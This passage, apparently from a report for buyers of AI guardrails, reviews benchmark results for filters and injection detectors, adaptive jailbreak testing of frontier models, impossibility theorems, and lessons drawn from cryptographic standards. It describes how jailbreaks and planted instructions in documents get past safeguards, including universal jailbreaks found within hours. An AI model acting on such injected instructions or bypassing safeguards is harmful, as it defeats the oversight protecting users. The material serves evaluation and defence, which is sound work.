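These rates also depend on how the tester words the question. Hu asked the general-purpose models to answer "A" to flag an item and "B" to let it through, then swapped the letters for four models on three benchmarks. In four of the twelve model-benchmark pairs, the model switched from mostly raising false alarms to mostly missing harm, or the reverse.

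### Cloud filters at default and strictest settings

The insurer may already have a filter from its cloud provider. Wavestone's *Benchmark of AI guardrails solutions* covers the filters from Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and six other guardrails. Wavestone, a consulting firm, left every product at its default settings and sent it a mix of prompts, about a third of them malicious. All three cloud filters had an F1 above 80%. Guardrails AI and NeMo Guardrails flagged every prompt, and LLM Guard flagged none.

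Those extreme results probably arose because Wavestone did little to set up the tools. It still recommends NeMo Guardrails for customers who need advanced customisation. But buyers who install a tool without configuring it could see similar results. The results also show that a tool can score well above zero on F1 without distinguishing malicious prompts from harmless ones, because blocking every prompt scores 50% when a third of them are malicious.

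Wavestone then used an automated attack tool on the three cloud filters, which blocked 95% to 97% of the attack prompts. Wavestone doesn't say how many prompts it used, so readers can't use the two-point spread to rank the products. This test contained only attacks, so it gives no false-positive rate. In the earlier mixed test, Azure never blocked a legitimate prompt. When Wavestone raised the sensitivity of Amazon's and Google's filters, they caught more attacks but also blocked more harmless prompts.

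Unit 42's *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?* shows how large that drawback can be. Unit 42 is the research team of Palo Alto Networks, which sells competing security products. Before March 2025, the team tested three cloud platforms with every filter at its strictest setting, using 1,000 harmless prompts and 123 malicious ones that had already worked against a model.

| Platform | Malicious prompts blocked at input | Harmless prompts blocked at input |
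|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 91% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 92% | 13.1% |

If these rates held for the insurer's 200,000 daily prompts, moving from Platform 2 to Platform 3 would catch about three more attacks a day and add about 25,000 false alarms.

These false-alarm rates might not hold for other buyers, because the false alarms came mostly from particular kinds of prompt. The thousand harmless prompts came from four datasets, on photography, general knowledge, maths and Python code. Platform 3 blocked 131 of them (13.1%), including 95 maths questions and 25 requests to review code. An insurer whose customers never ask about algebra could see a much lower rate. A software company might see a higher one, since all three platforms blocked at least one harmless request for a code review.

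Unit 42 withheld the platforms' names, saying it did so to keep the comparison impartial. Without the names, buyers can't use the figures to choose a product, and the providers can't easily dispute them.

Unit 42 put the same language model behind all three platforms and found that the model refused 109 of the 123 malicious prompts on its own. A test that checks only whether a harmful answer comes out would therefore give a guardrail credit for the model's refusals. Wavestone also had a model behind its filters, but doesn't explain whether refusals count towards the 95% to 97%.

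### Guardrails inside an agent

Most of these tests check only how well a guardrail filters chats, but an agent also reads documents and operates tools. For *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?*, Mozilla.ai, which develops open-source AI software, ran ten detectors on emails and tables that contained planted instructions, as the garage invoice did in the insurer's example.

Sentinel caught 82% of the planted instructions in emails but only 2% of those in tables, and its F1 fell from 0.87 to 0.03. PIGuard caught 96% and 94% respectively, and Mozilla.ai concluded that it "performed admirably". There are two reasons to doubt that conclusion. PIGuard wrongly flagged about a quarter of the harmless prompts, a rate that Mozilla.ai did not report but that can be calculated from its precision figures and dataset sizes. The attacks also came from BIPIA, the collection that Liu later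 found in PIGuard's training data.

The harmless cases in this test were ordinary chat prompts and included no emails or tables, so a detector could score well by flagging anything that looked like a table. The results don't show whether it would wrongly flag a legitimate invoice.

Mozilla.ai also asked two AI models to judge whether an agent had called the right tool with the right information. One of them, FlowJudge, had an F1 of 0.5 on each of three runs, but its verdicts on individual cases agreed only weakly between runs (about 0.26, where 1 is perfect agreement). A buyer who saw only the F1 scores would think the tool was mediocre but consistent.

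### A vendor tests its rivals

*A Comparative Evaluation of AI Agent Security Guardrails* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared DKnownAI Guard with Bedrock, Azure and Lakera Guard, and ranked DKnownAI best on both detection and false alarms. All eleven authors work for Beijing Caizhi Tech, the company behind DKnownAI, but they published their raw counts and their rules for scoring each product, so readers can check how much some of their choices mattered.

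One comparison used 1,018 items from eight public datasets. The datasets' makers had labelled every item harmful, but reviewers relabelled 166 as harmless. DKnownAI caught 822 of the remaining 852 harmful items, Lakera 812, Bedrock 743 and Azure 715. DKnownAI wrongly blocked 16 of the 166 harmless items, Bedrock 17, Lakera 21 and Azure 24.

The scope of the test suited DKnownAI Guard. Li and colleagues measured two kinds of risk, threats to an AI agent and requests for harmful content, and the product has a separate channel to detect each. They report only combined results, so a buyer can't see whether a rival was better at detecting one kind of risk.

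The choice of datasets could also have helped the company's product. Li and colleagues don't say whether the company had used any of the eight datasets to train or tune it. They describe one, CSSBench, as a test of "contextual" attacks, but its full title refers to "Chinese-Specific Adversarial Patterns", and a Beijing company may well have an advantage over foreign rivals on those. They also don't say how many items came from each dataset, so readers can't tell how much difference this made.

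The relabelling looks like the most suspicious step, since staff of one competitor may have decided which answers were correct. Li and colleagues don't say who the reviewers were, how often they agreed, or whether they knew how DKnownAI had classified each item. They do list the relabelling before the testing of the products, which is the right order. Readers can also use the published counts to undo the relabelling. If all 1,018 items count as harmful, as they were originally labelled, DKnownAI catches 82.3%, Lakera 81.8%, Bedrock 74.7% and Azure 72.6%. The ranking stays the same, but DKnownAI's lead over Lakera shrinks from ten items to five.

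The false-positive rates, between 9.6% and 14.5%, come entirely from items that somebody had once considered harmful. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and say that ordinary harmless messages would cause far fewer false alarms, so the insurer can't use these rates to estimate how many it would see. DKnownAI ranked first on this measure by one item, wrongly blocking 16 to Bedrock's 17.

According to an appendix, the test used different rules for what counted as a block. Any harm score above zero counted for Azure, but only high-confidence detections counted for Lakera. This probably made Azure look too quick to block and Lakera too slow. Lakera missed 40 harmful items. If it had flagged ten of those with lower confidence, counting those flags would have brought it level with DKnownAI on detection, though probably with more false alarms. Li and colleagues don't say how many lower-confidence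 flags there were.

Chance could also explain the gap between the top two. DKnownAI missed 30 items and Lakera missed 40, but Li and colleagues don't report how many items both products missed. Luck would be an unlikely explanation if all 30 of DKnownAI's misses were among Lakera's 40. But if the two products missed completely different items, a gap this large would occur more than a quarter of the time between equally good products.

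So the evidence that DKnownAI is better than Lakera is weak, but there is much stronger evidence that both caught more of these items than the two cloud filters, as configured. The gap is at least 69 items, and it remains when the relabelling is undone. Training on the same public datasets could still explain part of it.

### Do the rankings hold from one study to the next?

| Comparison | Who ran it | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
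|---|---|---|---|
| GuardBench | European Commission researchers | Not shown (F1 of 71 to 86) | Not shown |
| Kang and colleagues | Universities and Virtue AI | Finance: Granite Guardian 3B 86%, Bedrock 53%, Azure 0% | Roughly 20% on average in social media |
| Hu | A university researcher | Llama Guard 3 65.5%, ShieldGemma 49.8% | Below 33% for all four guardrails |
| Wavestone | A consulting firm | Amazon, Microsoft and Google filters 95% to 97% | Azure 0%, in a separate test |
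| Unit 42 | A security vendor | Three unnamed platforms: 53%, 91%, 92% | 0.1%, 0.6%, 13.1% |
| Mozilla.ai | An open-source developer | PIGuard 96% (emails) and 94% (tables), Sentinel 82% and 2% | PIGuard about 26%, Sentinel about 6% |
| Li and colleagues | DKnownAI's maker | DKnownAI 96.5%, Lakera 95.3%, Bedrock 87.2%, Azure 83.9% | DKnownAI 9.6%, Lakera 12.7%, Bedrock 10.2%, Azure 14.5% |

Detection rates don't carry over from one study to another. Azure's, for example, ranges from 0% to at least 95%. The order of the products is more stable. Eleven open models appear in both GuardBench and Kang and colleagues' tests, and the same three lead in both: two versions of Granite Guardian and the stricter version of NVIDIA's Aegis. When all eleven are ranked by average F1, the correlation between the two rankings is about 0.74, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship. The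 rankings differ most on Llama Guard 3 1B, the model whose answers seemed to be guesses, and MD-Judge, which did well on English prompts in GuardBench but caught almost nothing in Kang and colleagues' tests. That drop might be due as much to how the testers formatted the input as to the model.

Among the cloud filters, Bedrock caught more than Azure in all three studies that tested both. Azure had no false alarms in Wavestone's test but the most of any product in Li and colleagues' test. The results probably differ because Li and colleagues counted any harm score above zero as a block and took all their harmless items from collections of harmful ones.

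Testers can also change a ranking by how they instruct a product. ShieldGemma judges text against a written policy supplied by the user. Artificial Analysis compared it with other models on 7,232 prompts in *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, and wrote it a policy that covered more than the four types of harm Google advertises. Artificial Analysis ran the comparison in partnership with NVIDIA, whose models were among those tested, but it published the exact instructions for every model, so a sceptic could repeat the work.

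*Omni-UBench* (October 2026) is the most recent comparison and extends testing to guardrails that handle more than text. The paper notes that existing test sets for such guardrails consist mostly of unsafe requests, and so would favour products that block too much. *Omni-UBench* includes a set of harmless prompts that look like attacks, to test whether a guardrail responds to meaning or only to style.

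Labels may matter even more than settings. Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, gathered 32,460 items from nine safety datasets and had three AI models relabel them. The models agreed completely on 20,133 items, and human reviewers settled the other 12,327 (38%). That percentage overstates the disagreement about what is harmful, because complete agreement also required the models to choose the same categories of harm from a list of fifteen.

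Mo and colleagues then tested nine guardrail models against the new labels, and their accuracy ranged from 45% to 77%. They gave eight of the nine further training on items with these labels, and all eight then scored between 87% and 89%. Much of the original difference between the models therefore seems to have come from different definitions of harm, rather than from some models being better at recognising it. The improvement was also narrow. One of the eight, Qwen3Guard 8B, had an F1 of 91 on new items from the same datasets but only 37 on items from two datasets left out of the training.

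Some of the disagreements come from labelling mistakes in the benchmarks. In *CourtGuard*, Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues (2026) built a guardrail that judges an AI model's answers against a written policy, then examined cases where it disagreed with the existing labels. One benchmark had labelled as safe an answer that recommended cinnamon and raw eggs to treat diabetes. They give examples like this but no error rate. Because they checked cases where their own guardrail had lost points, correcting the labels could only raise its score, as with HaloGuard.

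Suleymanov and colleagues also had three people label a new set of answers using the safety policy of MLCommons, an industry group that publishes AI benchmarks. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard was right 92% of the time on this set, compared with an average of 82% across eight other test sets. They say they expected the higher score because the model's instructions follow the same policy the labellers used. CourtGuard, which also consults that policy, scored 92% too.

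## Can a test show that a guardrail will hold against people trying to defeat it?

Most published comparisons of guardrails use a fixed list of attacks. The tester sends each prompt once and counts how many the product blocks. An adaptive attacker can keep changing the prompt after each refusal, and may need only one that works.

Suppose the insurer's guardrail blocks 97 of the 100 attacks on a list. Someone who sends all 100 learns which three get through and can send only those three the next day, reducing the guardrail's detection rate against them to zero. A poor score on a list shows a real weakness, because anyone can copy the prompts that worked, but even a perfect score gives little assurance, since a guardrail that had memorised the list would get one too and might block nothing else. Most published defences with strong scores on fixed lists have failed when researchers adapted their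 attacks to them.

Even blind repetition helps an attacker, because small chances of success add up over many attempts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the model's resistance to injections hidden in third-party content as 99.79% per query, up from 96.23%. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 330 for an even chance of success, instead of 18. That is a large improvement, but sending 330 emails is easy. Real attempts aren't independent, and an attacker who learns from each refusal may need far fewer.

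OpenAI reports fixed and adaptive tests separately. In the adaptive tests, attackers respond to the model's answers over several turns. When they get *n* attempts, the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. The fixed tests use jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get forbidden help out of a model. OpenAI had attacker models write these prompts to beat its earlier models, so it says those models' lower scores are expected. This may explain part of the gap in its cyber jailbreak tests, where it reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%.

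OpenAI's automated tests of GPT-5.6 and outside testing by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave very different results. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the company spent over 700,000 GPU hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks, which work across many forbidden requests. The best one succeeded 10% of the time at first and never after OpenAI strengthened its safeguards. But AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber requests in every round of its testing, often within hours. OpenAI worked to fix the ones AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. AISI's testers had advantages that real attackers lack, such as seeing the safety monitor's reasoning and verdicts as they worked.

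### Vassilev's theorem

Vassilev, of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), argues in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (IEEE Security & Privacy, 2026) that no finite set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt. He builds on Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem, which says, roughly, that no finite set of rules can prove every true mathematical statement.

In Vassilev's terms, a policy is an organisation's decision about which prompts are unacceptable. Guardrails are whatever enforces the policy, including filters on training data and monitors. Vassilev treats them all as a "checker", a program that receives a statement and a proposed proof, and accepts only if the statement is true and the proof verifies it. The argument follows a version of Gödel's theorem that Gregory Chaitin published in 1974, which concerns the length of computer programs:

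1. The set of unacceptable prompts is infinite, because adding harmless words to one of them makes a longer one.
2. Pick a number *n*. Only finitely many programs have *n* bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. So for infinitely many unacceptable prompts it is true that "every program that outputs this prompt is longer than *n* bits".
3. Suppose the checker could verify that statement for some prompt. Then someone could write a program that searches through all unacceptable prompts and all possible proofs until the checker accepts one, and outputs the prompt in question.
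4. That program consists of a fixed amount of code plus the number *n*, which takes only about log₂ *n* bits to write down (20 bits if *n* is a million). For large *n* the program is much shorter than *n* bits, yet it outputs a prompt that no program so short can output.
5. This is a contradiction, so the checker never accepts a proof of the statement, even where the statement is true.

Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy doesn't follow from this proof. The checker can't verify a fact about the length of programs, but a guardrail doesn't need that fact. It has to recognise whether a prompt breaks the policy, and nothing in the proof rules that out. Step 3 even relies on the assumption that a program can pick out the unacceptable prompts, which is what guardrails supposedly can't do perfectly.

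A guardrail with the single rule "block everything" is also a counterexample, because it is finite and stops every adversarial prompt. Such a guardrail is useless, and Vassilev's definition of alignment requires a system to process acceptable prompts, but the proof never uses that requirement. A sound impossibility result would have to show that no guardrail can stop every adversarial prompt while letting the acceptable ones through.

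Vassilev offers a second theorem for real models, which accept prompts only up to a maximum length. But a maximum length makes the number of possible prompts finite, so a table with the right decision for each would be a perfect guardrail. Nobody could build the table, and Vassilev notes that there aren't enough resources on Earth even to test all the prompts. That obstacle is a lack of resources, though, and a result about limited resources would need a different proof.

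The conclusion may well be true anyway. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, describes universal jailbreaks for every system the institute had tested, and this is better evidence than the proof. But even with a sound proof that some prompt gets through, the buyer wouldn't know how often a guardrail fails or how much effort it takes to make it fail. The theorem would be as true of a product that misses one attack in a billion as of one that misses half, so a vendor can't use it to excuse a particular failure.

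NIST presented the result in June 2026 as a reason to abandon "one and done" security. It advises organisations to keep searching for new attacks, update their guardrails against the ones they find, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. This advice is sound even without the proof. Vassilev's stated goal is to make finding a new attack cost more than attackers can afford.

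### The finite-rulebook theorem

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, November 2026) proves a narrower theorem that avoids these problems. The theorem concerns an AI agent that writes small programs and a gatekeeper that reads each one and decides whether it may run. The gatekeeper has one rulebook of programs to allow and another of programs to refuse, and every entry needs evidence that a machine can check in finite time.

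Suppose a program must never email a customer's file to an outsider. If the program breaks this rule, running it for long enough will reveal this. But no method can confirm every program that keeps the rule. A program might try to solve a puzzle and send the file only if it finds a solution, so it is safe exactly when the puzzle has none. No method can settle this for every puzzle, because Alan Turing proved that no method can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop. One of Pérez-Acle's example programs looks for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes. It is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture, an open problem when Pérez-Acle wrote, is true. Test runs of up to a million steps found nothing wrong with the program.

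Two other rules are harder still, because no rulebook can confirm all their violations either. One requires that a program's output not depend on a secret, and the other requires that the program eventually answer every request.

The theorem concerns rulebooks that must also approve every safe program, so refusing everything is not a counterexample. It applies to code that an agent writes, not to the wording of a garage invoice. It is also a worst-case result, and the obstacle rarely arose in simulations with 2.2 million random programs. Pérez-Acle does not estimate the probability of harm. With a time limit, every rule can be checked, but a checker that is always right must run for nearly the whole limit on some programs.

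Pérez-Acle also proves that a gatekeeper can be useful without classifying every program, by working from a checkable list that includes everything it must allow and nothing it must refuse. The insurer, for instance, could accept only scripts made from a few approved database lookups, none of which can send email. This would reject many harmless scripts, but if the lookups work as intended, the vendor could truthfully claim that no accepted script will email a file, a stronger claim than any detection rate.

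### Measuring the effort an attack takes

For prompts, where no such guarantee is available, a test can measure how much effort a successful attack takes. Most published measurements cover safeguards that AI companies put around their own models, but testers could measure a separately sold guardrail the same way.

AISI counts the hours an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI, a research non-profit, estimates the cost in dollars of finding one, and counts a jailbreak as universal if it works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, which sells AI security services, gives the chance that a single attempt succeeds, using attacks from public competitions. The table also includes two AISI results that The Decoder and OpenAI reported.

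| Tester | System | Type of misuse | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, 2025 report | Two models released six months apart | Biological | 10 minutes for the first, over 7 hours for the second |
| AISI, via The Decoder, spring 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Cyber | 6 hours |
| AISI, via OpenAI, July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | Cyber | Often within hours |
| FAR.AI, July 2026 | Grok 4.5 | All domains tested | $58 |
| FAR.AI, July 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Not specified | Under $300 |
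| FAR.AI, July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | All domains tested | None found, estimated cost above $14,000 |
| Gray Swan, November 2026 | Gemini 4 Neon | Chemical, biological | 5.7% and 6.2% per attempt |
| Gray Swan, November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Chemical | 1.4% per attempt |

The two GPT-5.6 results look contradictory because the tests involved different kinds of attackers. The model withstood every attack FAR.AI ran, but FAR.AI used an automated toolkit and assumed an attacker who makes little effort. AISI's experts, who had inside information and could invent new attacks, broke the model within hours, and OpenAI then worked to fix what they found. A salesperson could accurately cite the first result, and a competitor could accurately cite the second.

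A successful attack puts an upper limit on the effort needed to defeat a guardrail. AISI's expert took seven hours, but someone else might find a quicker way. A failed attack is weaker evidence, because the tester may have chosen poor attacks. AISI warned in November 2026 that the choice of attacks can make evaluations of monitors misleading.

How long a guardrail holds also depends on the type of misuse. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on AISI's testing, Davies (2025) said that jailbreaks took about five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. A vendor that quoted only the five hours would make its guardrail look much stronger than it is against other misuse.

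*TRACE* (2026) gives a formula for the average effort per successful attack. If attackers spend an average effort of *b* on each goal and achieve a share *s* of their goals, each success takes an average effort of *b*/*s*. Suppose testers use 40 prompts on each goal against the insurer's guarded chatbot and achieve 10% of their goals, which makes 400 prompts per success. Without the guardrail, they use 6 prompts on each goal and achieve 80%, or 7.5 prompts per success. The guardrail has multiplied the number of prompts per success by about 53. This ratio is especially useful to someone buying a guardrail, because it leaves out the protection that the model already provides by refusing. If no attack succeeds, the ratio can't be calculated, and the vendor should report the total effort spent.

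Counting prompts can also mislead, because some attacks need far more computation per prompt than others. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) measured computation instead and found that, within a single model, the amount needed varied up to about fivefold between categories of harm. An average would hide the category that takes the least computation to attack, which is where a sensible attacker would start.

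If an attacker can make a fixed number of attempts, the useful figure is the chance that at least one succeeds. If Gray Swan's rates applied independently to each attempt, at least one of ten attempts at chemical misuse would succeed 13% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra and 44% of the time against Gemini 4 Neon. The harm from each success also matters. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reports a proposal from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to grade jailbreaks by the capability they give an attacker, their scope and how easy they are to use.

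Like detection rates, all these figures need a false-positive rate measured at the same settings. OpenAI acknowledged that the stricter safeguards on GPT-5.6 can get in the way of harmless users.

Figures for time to repair are harder to find. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, say that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but that researchers have no safe and reliable way to tell them. Some known flaws stay open. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) found that a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on its successor, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A guardrail's repair time should run from when someone reports the flaw until an outside tester can no longer exploit it, even with variations. The vendor's announcement of a fix is not enough. After AISI's six-hour success against GPT-5.5, OpenAI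 made several updates, but according to The Decoder, AISI could not verify how well the final version worked.

### Wording the claim and dating it

There is "no agreed way to judge" whether safeguards against biological misuse are effective, according to *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*. Guardrail vendors are in much the same position, so a claim has to include the conditions of the test behind it. A good one might read like this:

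> In October 2026, two outside testers each spent up to 80 hours trying to get an instruction hidden in a document past version 4.2 of the guardrail. They could see which attempts it blocked but not its scores. The guardrail was protecting the insurer's own chatbot and was set to a threshold that flagged 0.5% of harmless documents. The first successful attack came after 31 hours. The vendor released a fix six days later, and the same testers failed to defeat the updated version in another 20 hours.

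This gives the insurer more information than "99% detection": who attacked the product, their budget, which version they attacked and when. A stricter test would also give the testers the product's design, just as cryptographers assume an attacker knows a system's design.

The insurer can compare the 31 hours with what an attacker would gain. At $150 an hour, the attack costs $4,650. An attacker can spread that cost over all the vendor's customers, so the attack may be worthwhile even if one insurer's files aren't worth that much. Vassilev told NIST that attackers who find a flaw in one company's system usually soon exploit it in others with the same weakness.

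The result no longer applies once the vendor changes the product or its threshold, or the insurer changes the model or gives the chatbot new tools. An annual test can therefore soon be out of date. OpenAI published its GPT-5.6 card on 9 July 2026 and its GPT-6 Astra card on 3 September, and Gray Swan had a report on GPT-6.2 Astra by 17 November. An insurer that always used OpenAI's newest model would have replaced it twice in just over four months. The insurer also cannot assume that a more capable model is harder to attack. AISI found that differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks.

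The result also stops being valid when a working attack becomes public, even if the product hasn't changed. AISI's ten-minute figure came from a flaw that was already public, and the seven-hour figure came from an attack its expert had to develop. Attackers' tools also keep improving, so the claim needs an end date even if the product stays the same and no new attack becomes public. Three months seems reasonable at the present pace, though no study supports a particular number. Vendors can rerun old attacks with little effort after every update, as OpenAI does with its models. This can reveal that an old flaw has returned, but not that the update has created a new one.

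## What do cryptographers ask of a security claim, and how much of it applies to AI tools?

Cryptographers were judging claims that nobody can get past a defence long before AI vendors made any. One of their oldest rules comes from *La Cryptographie militaire* (1883), in which the Dutch-born linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs set out six requirements for an army's ciphers. One was that the system should not depend on secrecy and should cause no trouble if the enemy obtained it. In modern terms, only the key has to stay secret. The key is a string of digits that users can choose and replace, but they all share the same cipher, which is the procedure that uses the key to scramble messages.

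Kerckhoffs had a practical reason for the rule, since an army can change its keys overnight but not its whole system. The rule also makes a security claim checkable. If the designer publishes everything except the key, the claim becomes that someone who knows the whole design still can't read a message faster than by trying every key. A 128-bit key has 2^128 possible values, and a machine that tried a trillion a second would need about five billion billion years on average. Anyone can look for a faster method without the designer's permission, and finding one refutes the claim. If the design is secret, outsiders may fail to break it only because they don't know how it works.

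### Warning signs in the sales material

In the 1990s, many companies sold encryption that didn't work, which cryptographers called snake oil. *Snake Oil Warning Signs* (Curtin, 1998) is a guide for buyers who are not experts, and Schneier (1999) listed nine warning signs in *Crypto-Gram*. Schneier thought most bad products came from well-meaning people, because "anyone can create a cryptography product that he himself cannot break". Similarly, a guardrail vendor that tests only with attacks its own staff thought of may miss attacks that outsiders would find.

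Many of the signs have a close match in the AI safety claims described earlier.

| Warning sign | Example from cryptography | Similar wording or practice in AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Technical terms without an explanation | "Incremental base shift algorithm" | "Agent assurance", which doesn't tell a buyer what the product measures |
| A secret design | "World class secret key encryption", with no algorithm named | No public training data for 13 of the 15 detectors that Liu tested |
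| A claim to stop everything | "Unbreakable encryption", which someone broke in a day | CrowdStrike's "secures every layer of enterprise AI" |
| A boast without evidence | "The world's strongest commercially available software of its kind" | CrowdStrike's 99% "detection efficacy of prompt attacks", from internal tests |
| A standard that nobody can look up | "Military-grade" | Akamai's offer to help meet AI governance and compliance standards |
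| Unnamed experts | Analysis by "experienced security experts", with no references | The unnamed reviewers who relabelled 166 items in DKnownAI's comparison |
| A large number that doesn't measure security | A key of a million bits | OpenAI's 700,000 GPU hours of jailbreak searches, which measure effort but not the quality of the attacks |

Schneier also distrusted security proofs, because a correct proof may cover something other than the security of the product. Pérez-Acle's method guarantees that no accepted script will email a file, but a vendor who advertised that guarantee as "provably safe AI" would be selling snake oil. Another of Schneier's warning signs was the cracking contest, which offers a prize to anyone who breaks the product. An unclaimed prize may only mean that no capable attacker thought it worth the effort. Gray Swan's competitions are more informative, because the company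 publishes how often attacks succeed. Curtin warned about vendors who call rival products insecure without evidence. DKnownAI's maker published its counts, so at least that warning does not apply to it.

Some of the warning signs don't apply to AI tools. Nobody needs to ask whether a guardrail has a recoverable key. Both authors also told buyers to beware of products based on neural networks, which would rule out nearly every AI guardrail on the market. Their underlying objection was to new methods that specialists had not had years to attack. Schneier later compared such products to a doctor who offers tortilla-chip powder in place of a proven antibiotic. The objection to new methods does apply to AI guardrails, but buyers have no older, proven alternative to choose instead.

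Neither author treated the signs as proof. Curtin noted that reputable vendors sometimes sell good products with terrible marketing. A bad product can also show none of the signs. EncycloSearch quotes the security researcher Peter Gutmann on a file encryptor that uses a respected cipher with a 128-bit key, but makes the key from a password of eight capital letters. There are only about 209 billion such passwords, so the key provides less than 38 bits of strength. The AI equivalent might be a guardrail built on a well-regarded open model that checks the chat window but not the garage invoice. Its marketing could be modest and accurate, so a buyer would find the gap only by examining the installed product.

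### How a public competition chose AES

The best-known example of cryptographers checking claims in public is the competition for the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), the cipher that now protects much of the world's stored data and internet traffic. The US government's previous standard, DES, had a 56-bit key, which had become too short. People also distrusted DES because IBM had designed it with help from the National Security Agency (NSA), and both had left some of the design choices unexplained.

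In 1997, NIST invited anyone in the world to submit a replacement. Entrants had to publish their full design and the reasoning behind it, and give up royalties if they won. NIST accepted 15 candidates in August 1998 and asked the public to attack them. Cryptographers found a weakness in Magenta, Deutsche Telekom's entry, during the conference where the company presented it. A year later NIST reduced the field to five: MARS, RC6, Rijndael, Serpent and Twofish. In October 2000 it chose Rijndael, designed by the Belgian cryptographers Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, and published its reasons.

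People trusted the result without having to take NIST's word for it, partly because the entrants were among the best codebreakers in the world and each had a motive to break the others' designs. They all had the same information and the same definition of success. The NSA could not easily have planted a weakness in a cipher that two Belgians had designed and explained. In a poll at the final conference, 86 people viewed Rijndael favourably and 10 unfavourably, the largest margin of any finalist.

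Cryptographers have kept attacking AES since. The best-known shortcut against the full 128-bit version, published in 2011, is only about four times faster than trying every key, so it has no practical use. Cryptographers also attack deliberately weakened versions, with fewer rounds of scrambling, to see how much safety margin is left. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports a new attack of this kind on AES, but the attack affects no system in use.

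*Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* also describes a more serious attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme and a candidate in a later NIST competition. According to the post, HAWK had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. That review was evidence in HAWK's favour, but not enough. The competition still served its purpose, because the attack came before anyone had to rely on the scheme. Guardrails, by contrast, usually go on sale before they have faced serious attacks.

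### Secret ciphers that outsiders broke

MIFARE Classic was a chip used in contactless cards, including London's Oyster card and office door passes. Its maker, NXP, kept the cipher secret. Researchers photographed the chip's circuits under a microscope and began to reconstruct the cipher, and in 2008 a team at Radboud University in the Netherlands worked out the rest. The cipher had a short 48-bit key and other weaknesses, and the team could recover a key in under a second after one or two exchanges with a genuine reader. NXP went to court to stop publication and lost. By then customers had more than a billion of the cards, and a software update could not fix them.

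Police forces, emergency services and infrastructure operators have used the TETRA radio standard since the 1990s. Its ciphers were available only under non-disclosure agreements. In 2023 the Dutch firm Midnight Blue, which had extracted the ciphers from a radio, revealed that one of them, TEA1, cut its 80-bit key to 32 bits. An ordinary computer could try every remaining key within about a minute. The European standards body responsible for TETRA rejected the word "backdoor", saying that export rules had determined the cipher's strength. It later published the ciphers.

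In both cases, customers relied for years on a claim that only the vendor's side could examine. We know about these two cases because the failures became public. Other secret ciphers may be sound but unexamined by outsiders, so two examples can't give a failure rate for secret designs. They do show that secrecy delayed the discovery of flaws that specialists found fairly quickly once they had the design.

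### Published standards with unexplained choices

Publishing a design doesn't help much if the designer hides how they chose an important part of it. In 2006 NIST published a standard that included Dual_EC_DRBG, which generates random numbers that software uses to make keys. Anyone who can predict those numbers can work out the keys.

The generator uses two fixed points, *P* and *Q*, on an elliptic curve, a kind of curve whose points mathematicians can add together and so multiply by whole numbers. It keeps a secret number *s*. At each step it outputs *sQ*, slightly trimmed, and uses *sP* to make its next secret number. Nobody knows a practical way to recover *s* from *sQ*. But suppose whoever picked the two points made *P* = *dQ* and kept *d*. That person can multiply an output by *d*:

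*d*(*sQ*) = *s*(*dQ*) = *sP*

This gives the generator's next secret number, and with it every later output. The standard didn't explain where *P* and *Q* had come from. Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed out the danger in 2007, but NIST kept the generator in its standard until 2014, after documents leaked by Edward Snowden had pointed to the NSA. Meanwhile, products that included it had passed official validation of their cryptographic modules. Cook (2026), in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, states flatly that the NSA put a backdoor in the generator. The NSA has never admitted this. Public review let outsiders find the problem within about a year, but NIST took seven more years to change the standard.

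That affair made people more suspicious of a set of elliptic curves that NIST had published in 2000. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) recounts that the NSA supplied the "seeds" behind the curves without explanation. The designers had put each seed through a hash function, which turns any data into a short, unpredictable-looking number, and used the result to define the curve. They meant this to show that nobody had hand-picked the curve. But someone who knew of a secret weakness could have tried seed after seed until the hash produced a weak curve.

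This kind of suspicion was commercially useful. *A Riddle Wrapped in an Enigma*, by the mathematicians Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes, reports that supporters of the rival RSA system had accused the NSA of putting a backdoor in an earlier signature standard.

In October 2026 a team at Anthropic found where the seeds for the NIST elliptic curves came from. *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (Valsorda, 2026) explains that they were the output of an ordinary random number generator started from the computer's clock in 1997 and 1998. Valsorda, who had offered a bounty for the answer, wrote a separate version of the procedure and got the same seeds.

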